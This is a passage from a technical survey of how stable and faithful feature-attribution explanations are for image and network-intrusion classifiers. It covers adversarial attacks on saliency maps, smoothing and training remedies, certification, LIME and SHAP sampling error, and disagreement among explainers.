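They applied these attacks to 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs, changing pixel values by at most 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, which a viewer can hardly see. The explainers were the plain gradient, integrated gradients with 100 points on the path, and DeepLIFT. For all three, the attacks lowered the rank correlation and the top-1000 overlap far more than random noise of the same size did, without significantly changing the classifier's confidence. Integrated gradients was the hardest to attack. In one targeted example, the classifier still recognised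 a trailer truck, but the saliency map highlighted the cloud above it.

In *Robust Attribution Regularization*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019) later ran the same kind of attack on a flower classifier trained in the ordinary way. The integrated-gradients maps from before and after the attack shared only 8.1% of their top 1,000 pixels on average.

Dombrowski and colleagues went further and made the map match a target of their choice. Their search minimises

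$$\|h(x_{adv}) - h^t\|^2 + \gamma\,\|g(x_{adv}) - g(x)\|^2$$

where $h$ is the explanation, $h^t$ the target map, $g$ the network's output and $\gamma$ a weight. They gave a photograph of a dog the explanation of a cat, and in another case made the map spell out a sentence saying that someone had manipulated it. The attack worked on six explainers, with 100 images each. The second term keeps all the class probabilities nearly fixed, not just the top label, and the median change in the output was around 0.001. This rules out the possibility that the explanations moved because the classifier had become much less certain.

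Both attacks need access to the network's weights and use hundreds of steps per image. They show that some small changes to ordinary photographs distort the explanations, but not how often such changes occur by accident.

### Random noise and ordinary corruption

As a control, Ghorbani and colleagues randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 8. For all three explainers, on average less than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000. Two unrelated maps of a typical ImageNet photograph would share about 2%, so the maps kept much of their information, but an analyst reading off the most important individual pixels would get mostly new ones. The overall shape of the maps changed little. Top-1000 overlap therefore overstates how much random noise would appear to change a map to someone glancing at it, whereas the centre-of-mass attack produces a change that people notice.

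There is a simple reason for the gap between deliberate and random changes. Ghorbani and colleagues consider a model with the score $s(w^\top x)$, where $w$ is a list of weights and $s$ a smooth curve. When the input moves by $\delta$, each feature's gradient changes by the fraction

$$\frac{w^\top\delta\; s''(w^\top x)}{s'(w^\top x)}$$

If $w$ has length 1 and each feature moves by $\epsilon$ in a random direction, $w^\top\delta$ is typically about $\epsilon$, regardless of the number of features. An attacker who matches each direction to the sign of the corresponding weight can increase this to as much as $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so the attacker's effect can be up to 388 times the typical random one. For a network flow with 32 features, the ratio is below 6.

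This model is too simple to explain changes in the ranking of features, because all its attributions grow or shrink together. Changing the ranking takes at least one more layer. But the model's prediction about input size agrees with the researchers' finding that maps resisted attack better on CIFAR-10, which has 32-by-32-pixel images, than on ImageNet. For tabular data, results from photographs probably exaggerate how much worse an attack is than an accidental change to the input.

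Accidental changes also include compression, rotation and changes in lighting, which differ from independent noise on each pixel. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar's benchmark shows that these changes can reorder the importance rankings in fine-grained maps such as those from integrated gradients, while Grad-CAM's coarse maps change much less.

The distinction between accidental and deliberate changes to the input matters in medicine. Ghorbani and colleagues motivate their work with a pathologist who follows a saliency map and might take a biopsy from the wrong place, but their experiments use everyday photographs. A hospital that compresses its scans would learn more from recomputing the maps at its own compression setting than from a worst-case search, because compression errors aren't chosen to mislead the pathologist. The worst-case search would be the right test if someone could tamper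 with the scans.

### Averaging over noise

The best-known remedy is SmoothGrad. Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, proved what it computes:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{N}(x,\,\sigma^2 I)}\big[\nabla f(z)\big] = \nabla (f * q_\sigma)(x)$$

The right-hand side is the gradient of a blurred model, whose score at $x$ is the average of $f$ over Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ added to $x$. With unlimited samples, SmoothGrad therefore computes the exact gradient of this blurred model, which differs slightly from $f$.

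For the max function, the larger reading in each noisy copy gets all the credit. The average credit for $x_1$ is the probability that $x_1$ is larger after noise is added, $\Phi\big((x_1 - x_2)/(\sigma\sqrt{2})\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The remaining credit goes to $x_2$.

| Noise $\sigma$ | Attributions at (1.00, 0.99) | Attributions at (0.99, 1.00) | Score of the blurred model |
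|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | (1.00, 0.00) | (0.00, 1.00) | 1.000 |
| 0.01 | (0.76, 0.24) | (0.24, 0.76) | 1.002 |
| 0.1 | (0.53, 0.47) | (0.47, 0.53) | 1.052 |

SmoothGrad helps only when its noise is large compared with the gap between the readings. The noise can also make explanations less accurate at inputs where the original gradient was already reliable. At (1.00, 0.80), a small increase in packet size has no effect on the alarm, yet SmoothGrad with $\sigma = 0.1$ gives packet size 8% of the credit. This is correct for the blurred model but slightly wrong for the real one. Whether it makes SmoothGrad worse overall depends on the measure. SmoothGrad did better than the plain gradient on Yeh and colleagues' infidelity score, which covers a whole neighbourhood.

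The result also varies between runs. With 50 copies and $\sigma = 0.1$, the credit for packet rate at (1.00, 0.99) is 0.53 with a standard error of 0.07, so packet size would get more credit in about 30% of runs. Fixing the random seed makes the result reproducible but not more accurate.

Wang and colleagues also proved that the smoothed gradient changes by at most $2F/\sigma^2$ per unit of distance between inputs, where $F$ is the largest absolute score the model can give. The bound holds for any architecture, but it is loose. If the score is a probability, $F$ is 1, and $\sigma = 0.1$ gives a limit of 200. The two flows are 0.014 apart, so the bound allows their smoothed gradients to differ by 2.8, twice the size of the complete swap that SmoothGrad was supposed to prevent.

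Experiments are more encouraging, at least on large images. Wang and colleagues attacked each explainer on ordinary classifiers with changes of up to 2, 4, 8 and 16 on the pixel scale. They report the area under each curve on a logarithmic axis. Dividing by the width of that axis gives these averages for the top-k attack:

| Explainer | ImageNet, top-1000 overlap | ImageNet, rank correlation | CIFAR-10, top-20 overlap | CIFAR-10, rank correlation |
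|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 24% | 0.58 | 17% | 0.62 |
| Integrated gradients | 35% | 0.63 | 28% | 0.65 |
| SmoothGrad × input | 46% | 0.69 | 25% | 0.56 |

On ImageNet, noise averaging performs better than both integrated gradients and the gradient. On CIFAR-10, it performs worse than integrated gradients on both measures, and worse than even the gradient on rank correlation.

Averaging may also make attacks harder to reuse. An attacker can search for an input change that disturbs the plain gradient, which is quick to compute, and hope that it disturbs other explainers too. When Wang and colleagues tried this on 200 ImageNet photographs, the overlap averaged 34% for integrated gradients, about as low as in the direct attack, and 48% for SmoothGrad. They report no random-noise control, so some of the disturbance may be no more than random noise of the same size would cause.

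SmoothGrad does not change the classifier or its accuracy. It needs one forward and one backward pass for each noisy copy of the input, and according to Dombrowski and colleagues it typically uses 10 to 50 copies.

### Smoother activations

Dombrowski and colleagues' remedy achieves a similar effect in a single forward and backward pass. The live system keeps using the ReLU network for its decisions. When someone asks for an explanation, the explainer replaces ReLU with softplus, using a small $\beta$, and computes the gradient of that network. For a network with one layer, they proved that this gradient equals SmoothGrad with infinitely many noisy copies of the input and a particular bell-shaped noise distribution. For deeper networks, they observed only that the two methods' maps look similar.

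Smoothing the explanation by lowering $\beta$ brought manipulated maps back towards the originals, for other explanation methods as well as the gradient. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed explanation directly, but Dombrowski and colleagues found this substantially harder than attacking the unsmoothed one. They also found that the smoothing gave results comparable to SmoothGrad with much less computation.

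The smoothed network's output can differ considerably from the original's. In the max function, $\beta = 1$ splits the attributions at (1.00, 0.99) almost evenly, but the smoothed score is 1.69 instead of 1.00. With $\beta = 100$, the score is 1.003 and the attributions are (0.73, 0.27). Dombrowski and colleagues recommend a value around 1 for their image classifiers, but a sensible $\beta$ depends on the scale of each activation's inputs. An engineer who reuses a value from another system may end up explaining a model that behaves very differently from the one in use.

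They observe that, as $\beta$ falls, the gradient's maps come to resemble those of several other methods, including guided backpropagation, which failed Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation test. This resemblance is a reason to run the same test on the smoothed maps before relying on them, though it does not prove that smoothing discards what the network has learned.

### Training for stable attributions

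It is also possible to train the classifier itself so that its explanations move less. Chen and colleagues add a penalty to the usual training loss $\ell$:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\ell(x, y; \theta) + \lambda \max_{x' \in N(x, \epsilon)} \big\|\mathrm{IG}^{\ell_y}(x, x')\big\|_1\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's parameters, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $N(x, \epsilon)$ is the set of inputs close to $x$. $\mathrm{IG}^{\ell_y}(x, x')$ applies integrated gradients to the loss, with the training example $x$ as the baseline and its neighbour $x'$ as the input. Each round of training searches for the neighbour with the largest penalty, then adjusts the parameters to reduce that penalty.

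By completeness, these attributions sum to the change in the loss. If the penalty used the plain sum, with $\lambda = 1$, the formula would become adversarial training, the standard way to make a classifier's *predictions* resist small changes. The penalty uses absolute values so that a large positive change in one feature cannot cancel a large negative change in another.

Chen and colleagues tested this on four image datasets, attacking the integrated-gradients maps each time. Two of them show the range of outcomes:

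| Dataset | Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack on predictions | Top-k overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flower | Ordinary | 86.8% | 0.0% | 8.1% |
| Flower | Adversarial | 83.8% | 41.9% | 55.9% |
| Flower | Attribution penalty | 85.3% | 24.3% | 64.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary | 90.9% | 0.0% | 39.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Adversarial | 85.7% | 73.0% | 46.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Attribution penalty | 85.1% | 66.0% | 59.2% |

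On the flowers, the penalty raised the overlap from 8% to 65% and lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, but adversarial training alone accounts for most of that gain in overlap. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, the penalty had a larger advantage over adversarial training, and both methods lowered accuracy by more than five points. Combining the two reached 72% overlap on Fashion-MNIST with about the same accuracy.

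Networks are hard to train with this method. The penalty was still much larger than the ordinary loss when training stopped, and deeper networks became unstable, possibly because the calculation needs second derivatives. Wang and colleagues had similar trouble when they used it on CIFAR-10 as a baseline for their own method, which penalises the largest curvature of the loss around each training example. They approximate this curvature from a small matrix with one row and column per class, so they don't need to search for a worst-case nearby input.

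| Training on CIFAR-10 | Hours per epoch | Training accuracy | Top-20 overlap of gradient maps under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature penalty | 0.18 | 81.2% | 23% |
| Adversarial | 0.24 | 82.9% | 14% |
| Attribution penalty | 0.44 | 49.5% | 52% |

The overlaps are averages over attack sizes, calculated as before. The attribution penalty gives the most stable maps by far, but the network trained with it got half of its training examples wrong. A network that has learned little may well have stable gradients because they carry little information. The curvature penalty has a similar trade-off. Tripling its strength lowered the training accuracy after 25 epochs from 81% to 62%.

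Adversarial training looks poor in this table partly because of how Wang and colleagues set it up. They trained against changes of total length 0.25 on pixel values from 0 to 255, which is almost no change. They mention that the same training gives much better robustness when pixel values run from 0 to 1. On ImageNet, an existing network with stronger adversarial training kept 74% of its top 1,000 pixels under attack, compared with 24% for the ordinary network.

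Retraining is better for faithfulness because the explainer needs no blurring and describes the classifier that makes the decisions. But retraining produces a different classifier, which the operator has to validate again, and someone who only has access to a vendor's finished model cannot retrain it.

### Certifying a map pixel by pixel

All these remedies leave open whether a stronger attack would succeed. A certificate settles that question within a stated distance. Earlier certificates gave one similarity score for a whole map. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, developed one for each pixel:

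1. Run the explainer and binarise the map. The top $K$% of pixels become 1 ("important") and the rest become 0.
2. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the input, and compute and binarise the map again. Repeat for $n$ noisy copies.
3. For each pixel, count how often it was 1 and how often it was 0.
4. If a statistical test shows that one label has a probability above a threshold $\tau$, certify the pixel with that label. Otherwise abstain.

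A certified pixel keeps its label for every input within the radius

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The reasoning is that moving the input also moves the cloud of noisy copies around it. If the cloud moves by less than $R$, a label with a probability above $\tau$ can lose some of its majority, but cannot fall below one half. With the settings in the experiments, $\sigma = 0.15$ and $\tau = 0.75$, the radius is $0.15 \times 0.674 = 0.10$. The test used 100 copies and a confidence level of 99.9%.

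The certificate can be computed without knowing how the explainer works. Anani and colleagues applied it to 12 explainers and five ImageNet classifiers. For maps computed at the input pixels of a ResNet-18 network, the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation had close to 0% of their pixels certified. Two explainers, RISE and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), did far better. RISE covers the image with random masks and averages the masks, weighted by the scores they produce. LRP passes the score back through the network one layer at a time, dividing it among the neurons that contributed.

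A high share of certified pixels can be meaningless. At the network's last spatial layer, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation had the highest shares because they produced nearly the same grid pattern for any image. Anani and colleagues detected this with a localisation test, in which the explainer has to pick out the right photograph from a grid of four. The two methods did no better than chance. RISE and LRP did well in this test, and deleting their certified pixels caused the steepest drop in the classifier's confidence.

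The certified radius, which limits the total length of the change across the whole image, is small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual in this kind of work, Ghorbani and colleagues' largest perturbation has a length of about 12, roughly 120 times the radius. The small radius is one reason LRP can do well here even though Dombrowski and colleagues made it produce arbitrary maps. The other is that the certificate covers the majority vote over noisy copies, not LRP's map of the original image.

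A larger radius needs either more noise, which makes the maps less consistent, or a higher threshold, which needs more copies. At $\tau = 0.95$, no explainer had any certified pixels because 100 copies were too few. A pixel whose true probability is exactly 0.95 would get the same label in all 100 copies about 0.6% of the time, but a test at 99.9% confidence allows at most 0.1%.

Computation is the main obstacle to live use. An integrated gradient with 100 points on its path needs 100 gradient evaluations, so 100 noisy copies need 10,000. RISE used 6,000 masks per map, so certifying one image with 100 copies would take 600,000 forward passes. Anani and colleagues tested only 100 images because sampling requires so much computation, and they give no running time per image. As a rough guide, El-Mahmoud and colleagues took 54.6 milliseconds per integrated gradient on network flows, which are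 far smaller than photographs. At that speed, 100 copies would take about 5.5 seconds one after another. LIME would take nearly three minutes.

### A cheaper guarantee about a different question

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, offer a guarantee that needs only 150 forward passes once the explanation exists. They start from the features that an explainer ranks highest, in their experiments the top quarter, and hide all the others. Then they reveal up to $r$ of the hidden features at random and check whether the classifier's prediction stays the same. The soft stability rate is the probability that it does:

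$$\tau_r = \Pr_{\alpha' \sim \Delta_r(\alpha)}\big[f(x \odot \alpha') \cong f(x \odot \alpha)\big]$$

Here $\alpha$ marks the features in the explanation, $x \odot \alpha$ is the input with all other features hidden, $\Delta_r(\alpha)$ contains every set that adds at most $r$ features to $\alpha$, and $\cong$ means that the predictions agree. (This $\tau_r$ is unrelated to the threshold $\tau$ above.) In one of their examples, LIME selects patches of a photograph that are enough for the classifier to recognise a loggerhead sea turtle, but revealing three more patches changes the prediction to a coral reef.

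Because each trial ends in a yes or a no, a standard inequality gives the number of samples needed to estimate the rate to within $\varepsilon$ with probability $1 - \delta$:

$$N \ge \frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

With both set to 0.1, $N$ is 150, regardless of the number of features or model size. On image classifiers, LIME and SHAP had higher rates than the gradient-based methods, and all of them beat randomly selected features. On RoBERTa, a language model, the explainers had similar rates.

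Jin and colleagues also smoothed the classifier by averaging its predictions over inputs with randomly hidden features. Earlier guarantees of this type required heavy smoothing, which badly reduced accuracy. Hiding half the features or fewer generally improved the stability rate with little loss of accuracy, particularly for transformers, possibly because their training already involves hiding parts of the input. Unlike SmoothGrad, this smoothing changes the classifier's decisions as well as the explanation.

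Soft stability cannot replace the pixel certificate, because it holds the input fixed and never recomputes the explanation. Suppose the alarm in the max function example fires at any score above 0.9. The gradient selects packet rate for (1.00, 0.99) and packet size for (0.99, 1.00). Either reading alone sets off the alarm, and revealing the other does not stop it, so both explanations have a perfect soft stability rate even though they select different features for almost identical flows. The rate is also an average over random additions of features, so at a rate of 0.95 an attacker could still find one of the 5% that change the prediction.

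## Explanations built by querying the model on altered inputs

LIME and KernelSHAP run the model on altered copies of an input and fit a linear model to the scores. Even if the input and the model stay fixed, the explanation can change with the random draw of copies and with the settings that determine which copies the explainer can draw. Extra computation reduces only the variation from the random draw.

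### Sampling error

In the two-feature classifier used earlier to illustrate Shapley values, packet size raises the attack score by 0.1 when added first and by 0.4 when added second. An explainer that samples one random order returns one of these two numbers, but the correct value is their average, 0.25. Averaging over $n$ random orders gives a standard error of $0.15/\sqrt{n}$, so quadrupling the number of orders halves the error, for example from 0.015 with 100 orders to 0.0075 with 400.

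Ranking the features correctly can take far more random orders. For the max function at (1.00, 0.99), each random order gives nearly all the credit to one feature, but the true Shapley values differ by only 0.01. An explainer would need about 26,500 random orders to rank packet rate first in 95% of runs.

In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) trained a random forest of 500 decision trees on breast-cancer records and ran LIME 100 times on one test record, with 1,000 altered copies per run. Each run selected five features, but only three appeared consistently, and their order varied.

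Their remedy chooses the number of copies automatically. LIME often selects features one at a time, taking whichever is most correlated with the part of the score that the linear model does not yet explain. Let $\hat c_1$ and $\hat c_2$ be the two highest correlations, estimated from $n$ copies. A second run would put them in the same order with probability of about $1-\alpha$ or more if

$$\hat c_1 - \hat c_2 > Z_\alpha \sqrt{\frac{2 s^2}{n}}$$

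where $s^2$ is the variance that a single copy contributes to the difference and $Z_\alpha$ is a quantile of the normal distribution. The 2 appears because both runs contain sampling error. If the gap is too small, S-LIME calculates how many copies would be enough and starts again. Suppose 1,000 copies leave a 20% chance that the order will flip. Reducing it to 5% takes about 3,800. The algorithm also needs a cap, because no number of copies can separate two features that matter equally.

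KernelSHAP behaves similarly. In *Improving KernelSHAP*, Covert and Lee (2020) proved that the variance of a slightly modified, unbiased version falls in proportion to $1/n$. In 250 runs on one census record, random variation rather than bias caused almost all of the original version's error. Covert and Lee also estimate the variance during the run, so the explainer can stop at a chosen precision. They pair each sampled set of features with its complement, which reduces the error for the same number of queries.

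Guarantees for LIME are much weaker. *GLIME* (2023) proves that the coefficients come within $\epsilon$ of their limit, with probability $1-\delta$, if the number of copies is of the order

$$n \sim \epsilon^{-2}\, d^5\, 2^{4d}\, e^{4/\sigma^2} \log(4d/\delta)$$

where $\sigma$ is the width of the neighbourhood. With 32 features, $2^{4d}$ alone is about $3 \times 10^{38}$. This many copies would be enough, but LIME may need far fewer. A bound in *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) grows only as $d^7$. Both bounds contain the same exponential in the width, which rises from 55 to about 8.9 million when the width halves from 1 to 0.5. In a narrow neighbourhood nearly every copy has a negligible weight, so the regression rests on very few of them.

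Repeatability varies widely between datasets. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (Yaacov, Blake and Chockler, 2026) explained predictions about ongoing processes, such as hospital cases, from event logs. It used 22 datasets, with ten cases from each and ten random seeds per case. For a neural network, LIME's stability index, where higher values mean more similar explanations across runs, ranged from 0.28 to 0.96 and tended to fall as the event sequences grew longer. KernelSHAP ran out of memory on 12 datasets. On the other ten, its index was at least 0.78 for the seven with 26 or fewer kinds of event, but at most 0.34 for the three with more than 300.

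### What a fixed seed leaves unchanged

As with SmoothGrad, fixing the random seed makes LIME's explanations repeatable but not more accurate. Repeatability is enough for an examiner who only has to reproduce an old result. Replacing the randomly altered inputs with a fixed set, such as the training rows nearest to the original input, also makes the explanation repeatable, but it then depends on which rows the engineer chose.

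Larger samples reduce the error, but the explanation they converge to depends on the width of the neighbourhood. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* proves that one LIME variant has the same limit as SmoothGrad. Therefore, at (1.00, 0.99) on the max function, a neighbourhood of width 0.001 gives packet rate all the credit, and a width of 0.1 gives it 53%. With unlimited queries, an engineer could reproduce either answer exactly and still not know which width to use. *Regional Explanations* (2026) notes that the width is especially hard to choose when there are many features.

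*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) compares three kinds of local model for LIME: a linear model, an ordinary decision tree and a neural decision tree. The linear model and the ordinary tree gave almost identical explanations across runs, with cosine similarities near 1. The neural tree's explanations varied slightly more, but on a diabetes dataset it matched the classifier best, with a fidelity score of 0.920, compared with 0.886 for the linear model and 0.562 for the ordinary tree. The paper suggests that some variation between runs is useful because it raises the chance of finding a faithful explanation. This helps only users who run the explainer several times and can identify the best run.

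### Background data and impossible inputs

SHAP fills in missing features from background data, so its attributions depend on that data. If the background is normal traffic, a flood's high packet rate stands out and may get most of the credit. If the system refreshes the background from recent traffic during the flood, most background flows also have a high packet rate, and the feature gets little credit for the same flow. As with any change of baseline, both attributions can be correct, but an analyst would see the explanation change during the attack.

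LIME's altered copies of a flow can be impossible, like the flows SHAP creates when it fills in features independently. For example, a copy of a UDP flow can have TCP flags set, although only TCP packets carry them. The classifier was not trained on such flows, so its scores on them may be arbitrary, yet LIME includes them in its regression like any others.

An explainer can avoid this by filling in only values that fit the known features, but the attribution then means something different. Take a classifier that gives TCP flows a score of 1 and all others 0. Add a second feature, "has a TCP header", which always matches the protocol and which the classifier ignores. If half of all traffic is TCP, the Shapley values for a TCP flow are:

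| Feature | Filled in independently | Filled in consistently |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol is TCP | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Has a TCP header | 0 | 0.25 |

Independent filling queries the classifier about impossible flows, such as TCP flows with no TCP header, but it correctly gives no credit to the header, which the classifier ignores. Consistent filling avoids impossible flows but gives the header half the credit, because learning that a flow has a TCP header raises its expected score from 0.5 to 1. Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions agree only when the features are independent.

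Researchers disagree about which version is misleading. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) treats credit for an unused feature as an error. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, object that independent filling can hide a model's implicit dependence on a sensitive attribute. If a lending model used postcode as a stand-in for race, for example, independent filling would give race no credit. That would be accurate about which columns the model reads, but it would hide the fact that the model's decisions track race.

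### An audit of intrusion detectors

For their audit, El-Mahmoud and colleagues wrote rules for valid network flows and rebuilt four explainers around them. Under these rules, durations cannot be negative, the longest packet must be at least as long as the average one, TCP flags must be zero outside TCP, and a stored range must equal the maximum minus the minimum.

They also proved an invariance theorem. If two classifiers return identical results for every flow that obeys the rules, and the explainer queries only such flows, it gives both classifiers the same explanation for the same flow and random seed. The proof proceeds one query at a time, since the same query gets the same result, which leads to the same next query. Conversely, if a rule-breaking query can affect the explanation, two sets of model responses can match on every valid query and still produce different explanations. For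 gradient methods, the theorem requires the gradients to match as well as the scores.

The theorem removes one source of error but does not ensure that the explanation is correct, because an explainer that returned the same numbers for every flow would also satisfy it.

The rule-respecting version of LIME samples a protocol from the training data, samples the discrete features from rows with that protocol, adds noise to the continuous features, and repairs any values that break a rule. SHAP uses harmless traffic as its background data, but only KernelSHAP's queries are repaired. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT use a real training flow near the decision boundary as the baseline instead of zeros. Integrated gradients also switches discrete features in one step, so that no flow along its path mixes TCP with another protocol.

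The researchers tested a neural network, a random forest and XGBoost (an ensemble of decision trees) on four public datasets. The LIME results were:

| Dataset | Classifier | Repeatability: standard | Repeatability: rule-respecting | Faithfulness: standard | Faithfulness: rule-respecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | Neural network | 0.17 | 0.52 | −0.05 | 0.20 |
| NSL-KDD | Random forest | 0.23 | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.66 |
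| NSL-KDD | XGBoost | 0.15 | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| CIC-IDS-2017 | Neural network | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.50 | −0.05 |
| CIC-IDS-2017 | Random forest | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| CIC-IDS-2017 | XGBoost | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Neural network | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.19 | −0.14 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Random forest | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| UNSW-NB15 | XGBoost | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | Neural network | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.49 | −0.30 |
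| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | Random forest | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | XGBoost | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.31 | −0.07 |

Repeatability here is the Jaccard overlap of the top features between runs. In the six cases where standard LIME repeated perfectly, the rule-respecting version averaged 0.575, meaning that two runs shared roughly 73% of their top features. In the other six, the rule-respecting version was more repeatable, averaging 0.58 against standard LIME's 0.31. Respecting the rules therefore does not make LIME less repeatable in general.

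To measure faithfulness, El-Mahmoud and colleagues replaced the top-ranked features with their averages and correlated the fall in the score with the size of the attributions. The correlation changed sign in five of the 12 cases, including all four with the neural network. Four of the five changes were from positive to negative. This may not mean that the rule-respecting version of LIME is less faithful, because replacing features with averages can itself create impossible flows, and the measure may therefore favour an explainer that also queries such flows. The result depends on which inputs the explainer and the test use, so the experiment cannot settle which version is more faithful.

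SHAP, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT repeated perfectly in both versions because their calculations were deterministic. Their average faithfulness still ranged from 0.43 to 0.80.

The rule-respecting versions were much slower:

| Explainer | Classifier | Standard (ms) | Rule-respecting (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | Neural network | 0.01 | 6.7 |
| Integrated gradients | Neural network | 0.70 | 54.6 |
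| SHAP | Neural network | 65.1 | 828.8 |
| SHAP | Random forest | 13.9 | 248.5 |
| SHAP | XGBoost | 0.1 | 1,990.7 |
| LIME | All three | 92–127 | 1,691–1,738 |

LIME took 14 to 18 times as long. The researchers report neither the hardware nor the sample sizes, so the figures are more useful for comparing methods than for planning a system. Part of the slowdown for DeepLIFT and integrated gradients may come from searching for a baseline flow. That baseline depends only on the class, so a live system could choose it in advance.

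The audit also attacked the neural network with small changes to each flow, repaired the flows and compared the attributions before and after. The new baselines raised the cosine similarity, averaged over attack sizes, from −0.02 to 0.45 for DeepLIFT and from 0.21 to 0.41 for integrated gradients, but lowered it slightly for LIME and from 0.22 to 0.12 for SHAP. The attacks were meant to change the classifier's decision, and at a medium size they still did so for about half of the flows after repair. A changed decision should have a different explanation, so the similarity figures do not measure stability alone.

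Explanations that are unreliable for single flows may still be useful in aggregate. The researchers averaged attributions over 5,000 flows to decide which features to drop. Using the rule-respecting integrated gradients removed 90.5% of the features and lowered weighted F1, an accuracy measure, by 0.9 points. Principal component analysis, a standard way to compress data, removed 80.6% and lowered weighted F1 by 0.7 points.

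The audit did not count how often the standard explainers broke the rules. A flow that obeys the rules can still be unrealistic, because the rule-respecting LIME draws discrete features separately after choosing a protocol.

### Hiding a bias from the explainer

Impossible inputs matter even more when the model's owner wants to mislead the person explaining it. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a model can discriminate against real people but behave harmlessly on the explainer's queries, because the queries do not look like real data. The paper's models decided purely by race or gender on criminal-justice, crime and credit datasets, yet standard LIME and SHAP did not identify the sensitive attribute as important. *SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) replicated the result on the criminal-justice data and found combinations of LIME and SHAP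 that detected the bias substantially better.

The direct defence is to query the model on realistic inputs. *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception* (2021) replaces the usual altered copies with samples from a generator trained on real data. This makes the explainers harder to fool, but how well it works depends on the generator. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2022) instead detects models that treat the explainer's queries abnormally. SHAP was easier to defend than LIME because its queries are more realistic. This defence needs realistic samples, which can be expensive to collect.

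As the TCP example shows, realistic queries can also make an explanation less accurate by attributing importance to a feature the model ignores. An auditor might then wrongly conclude that a model uses race when it uses only something correlated with race. A company explaining its own intrusion detector has no reason to deceive itself, but querying the detector on impossible flows can still mislead the company, though less severely, because training does little to control the detector's behaviour on such flows.

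### Explainers that disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) found in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* that explainers often disagree even when each has enough samples, which suggests that sampling noise is not the main problem. They compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods on four datasets, running the sampling methods until the results settled or with far more samples than usual. For a neural network trained on the criminal-justice data, 10 of the 15 pairs of explainers had negative rank correlations on multiple cases. On news articles, for most pairs, fewer than 10% of the top features had the same position in both explanations.

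Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. The gradient and SmoothGrad measure how fast the score changes, while integrated gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input also account for how far each feature is from its baseline. The methods within each pair agreed closely, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. The unit of explanation also matters. LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 on photographs divided into regions, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had one of 0.001 on individual pixels.

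Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had encountered disagreements between explanation methods at work. In a separate survey, 86% of responses described either using an arbitrary rule to resolve these disagreements, such as picking a favourite method, or having no way to resolve them.

In the audit of intrusion detectors, the average rank correlation between configurations was only 0.26 to 0.31, depending on the dataset. That average mixes different classifiers, which may legitimately have different explanations. A cleaner comparison used one neural network on NSL-KDD, where LIME and SHAP had a correlation of −0.137. The rule-respecting versions agreed more with one another (0.37) than the standard versions did (0.22). The strongest agreement, above 0.91 on three datasets, was between DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, which used the same baseline. Their agreement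 is weak evidence that either is right, because explainers that share a baseline can also share its faults.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that explainers agree about it. Analysts would then not have to choose between conflicting charts, but the training changes the classifier, and agreement alone would not show that the explanations are correct.

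### An impossibility theorem and its premises

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask whether an attribution can reveal how the score responds when one feature changes moderately. An analyst might want to know whether a slightly lower packet rate would lower the attack score. Their theorem has four premises:

1. The attributions are complete, so they sum to the score minus the average score over the baseline.
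2. The method is linear in the following sense: if the model simply adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get alone.
3. The baseline includes values of the feature outside the neighbourhood in question. One distant training row is enough for SHAP, and a baseline of zero usually qualifies for integrated gradients.
4. The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with a simple piecewise linear shape elsewhere. Moderately sized ReLU networks qualify.

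Under these premises, no test based on the attribution alone can guarantee better results than random guessing for every model in the class. The guaranteed true positive and true negative rates of any such test sum to at most 1, which a coin flip also achieves.

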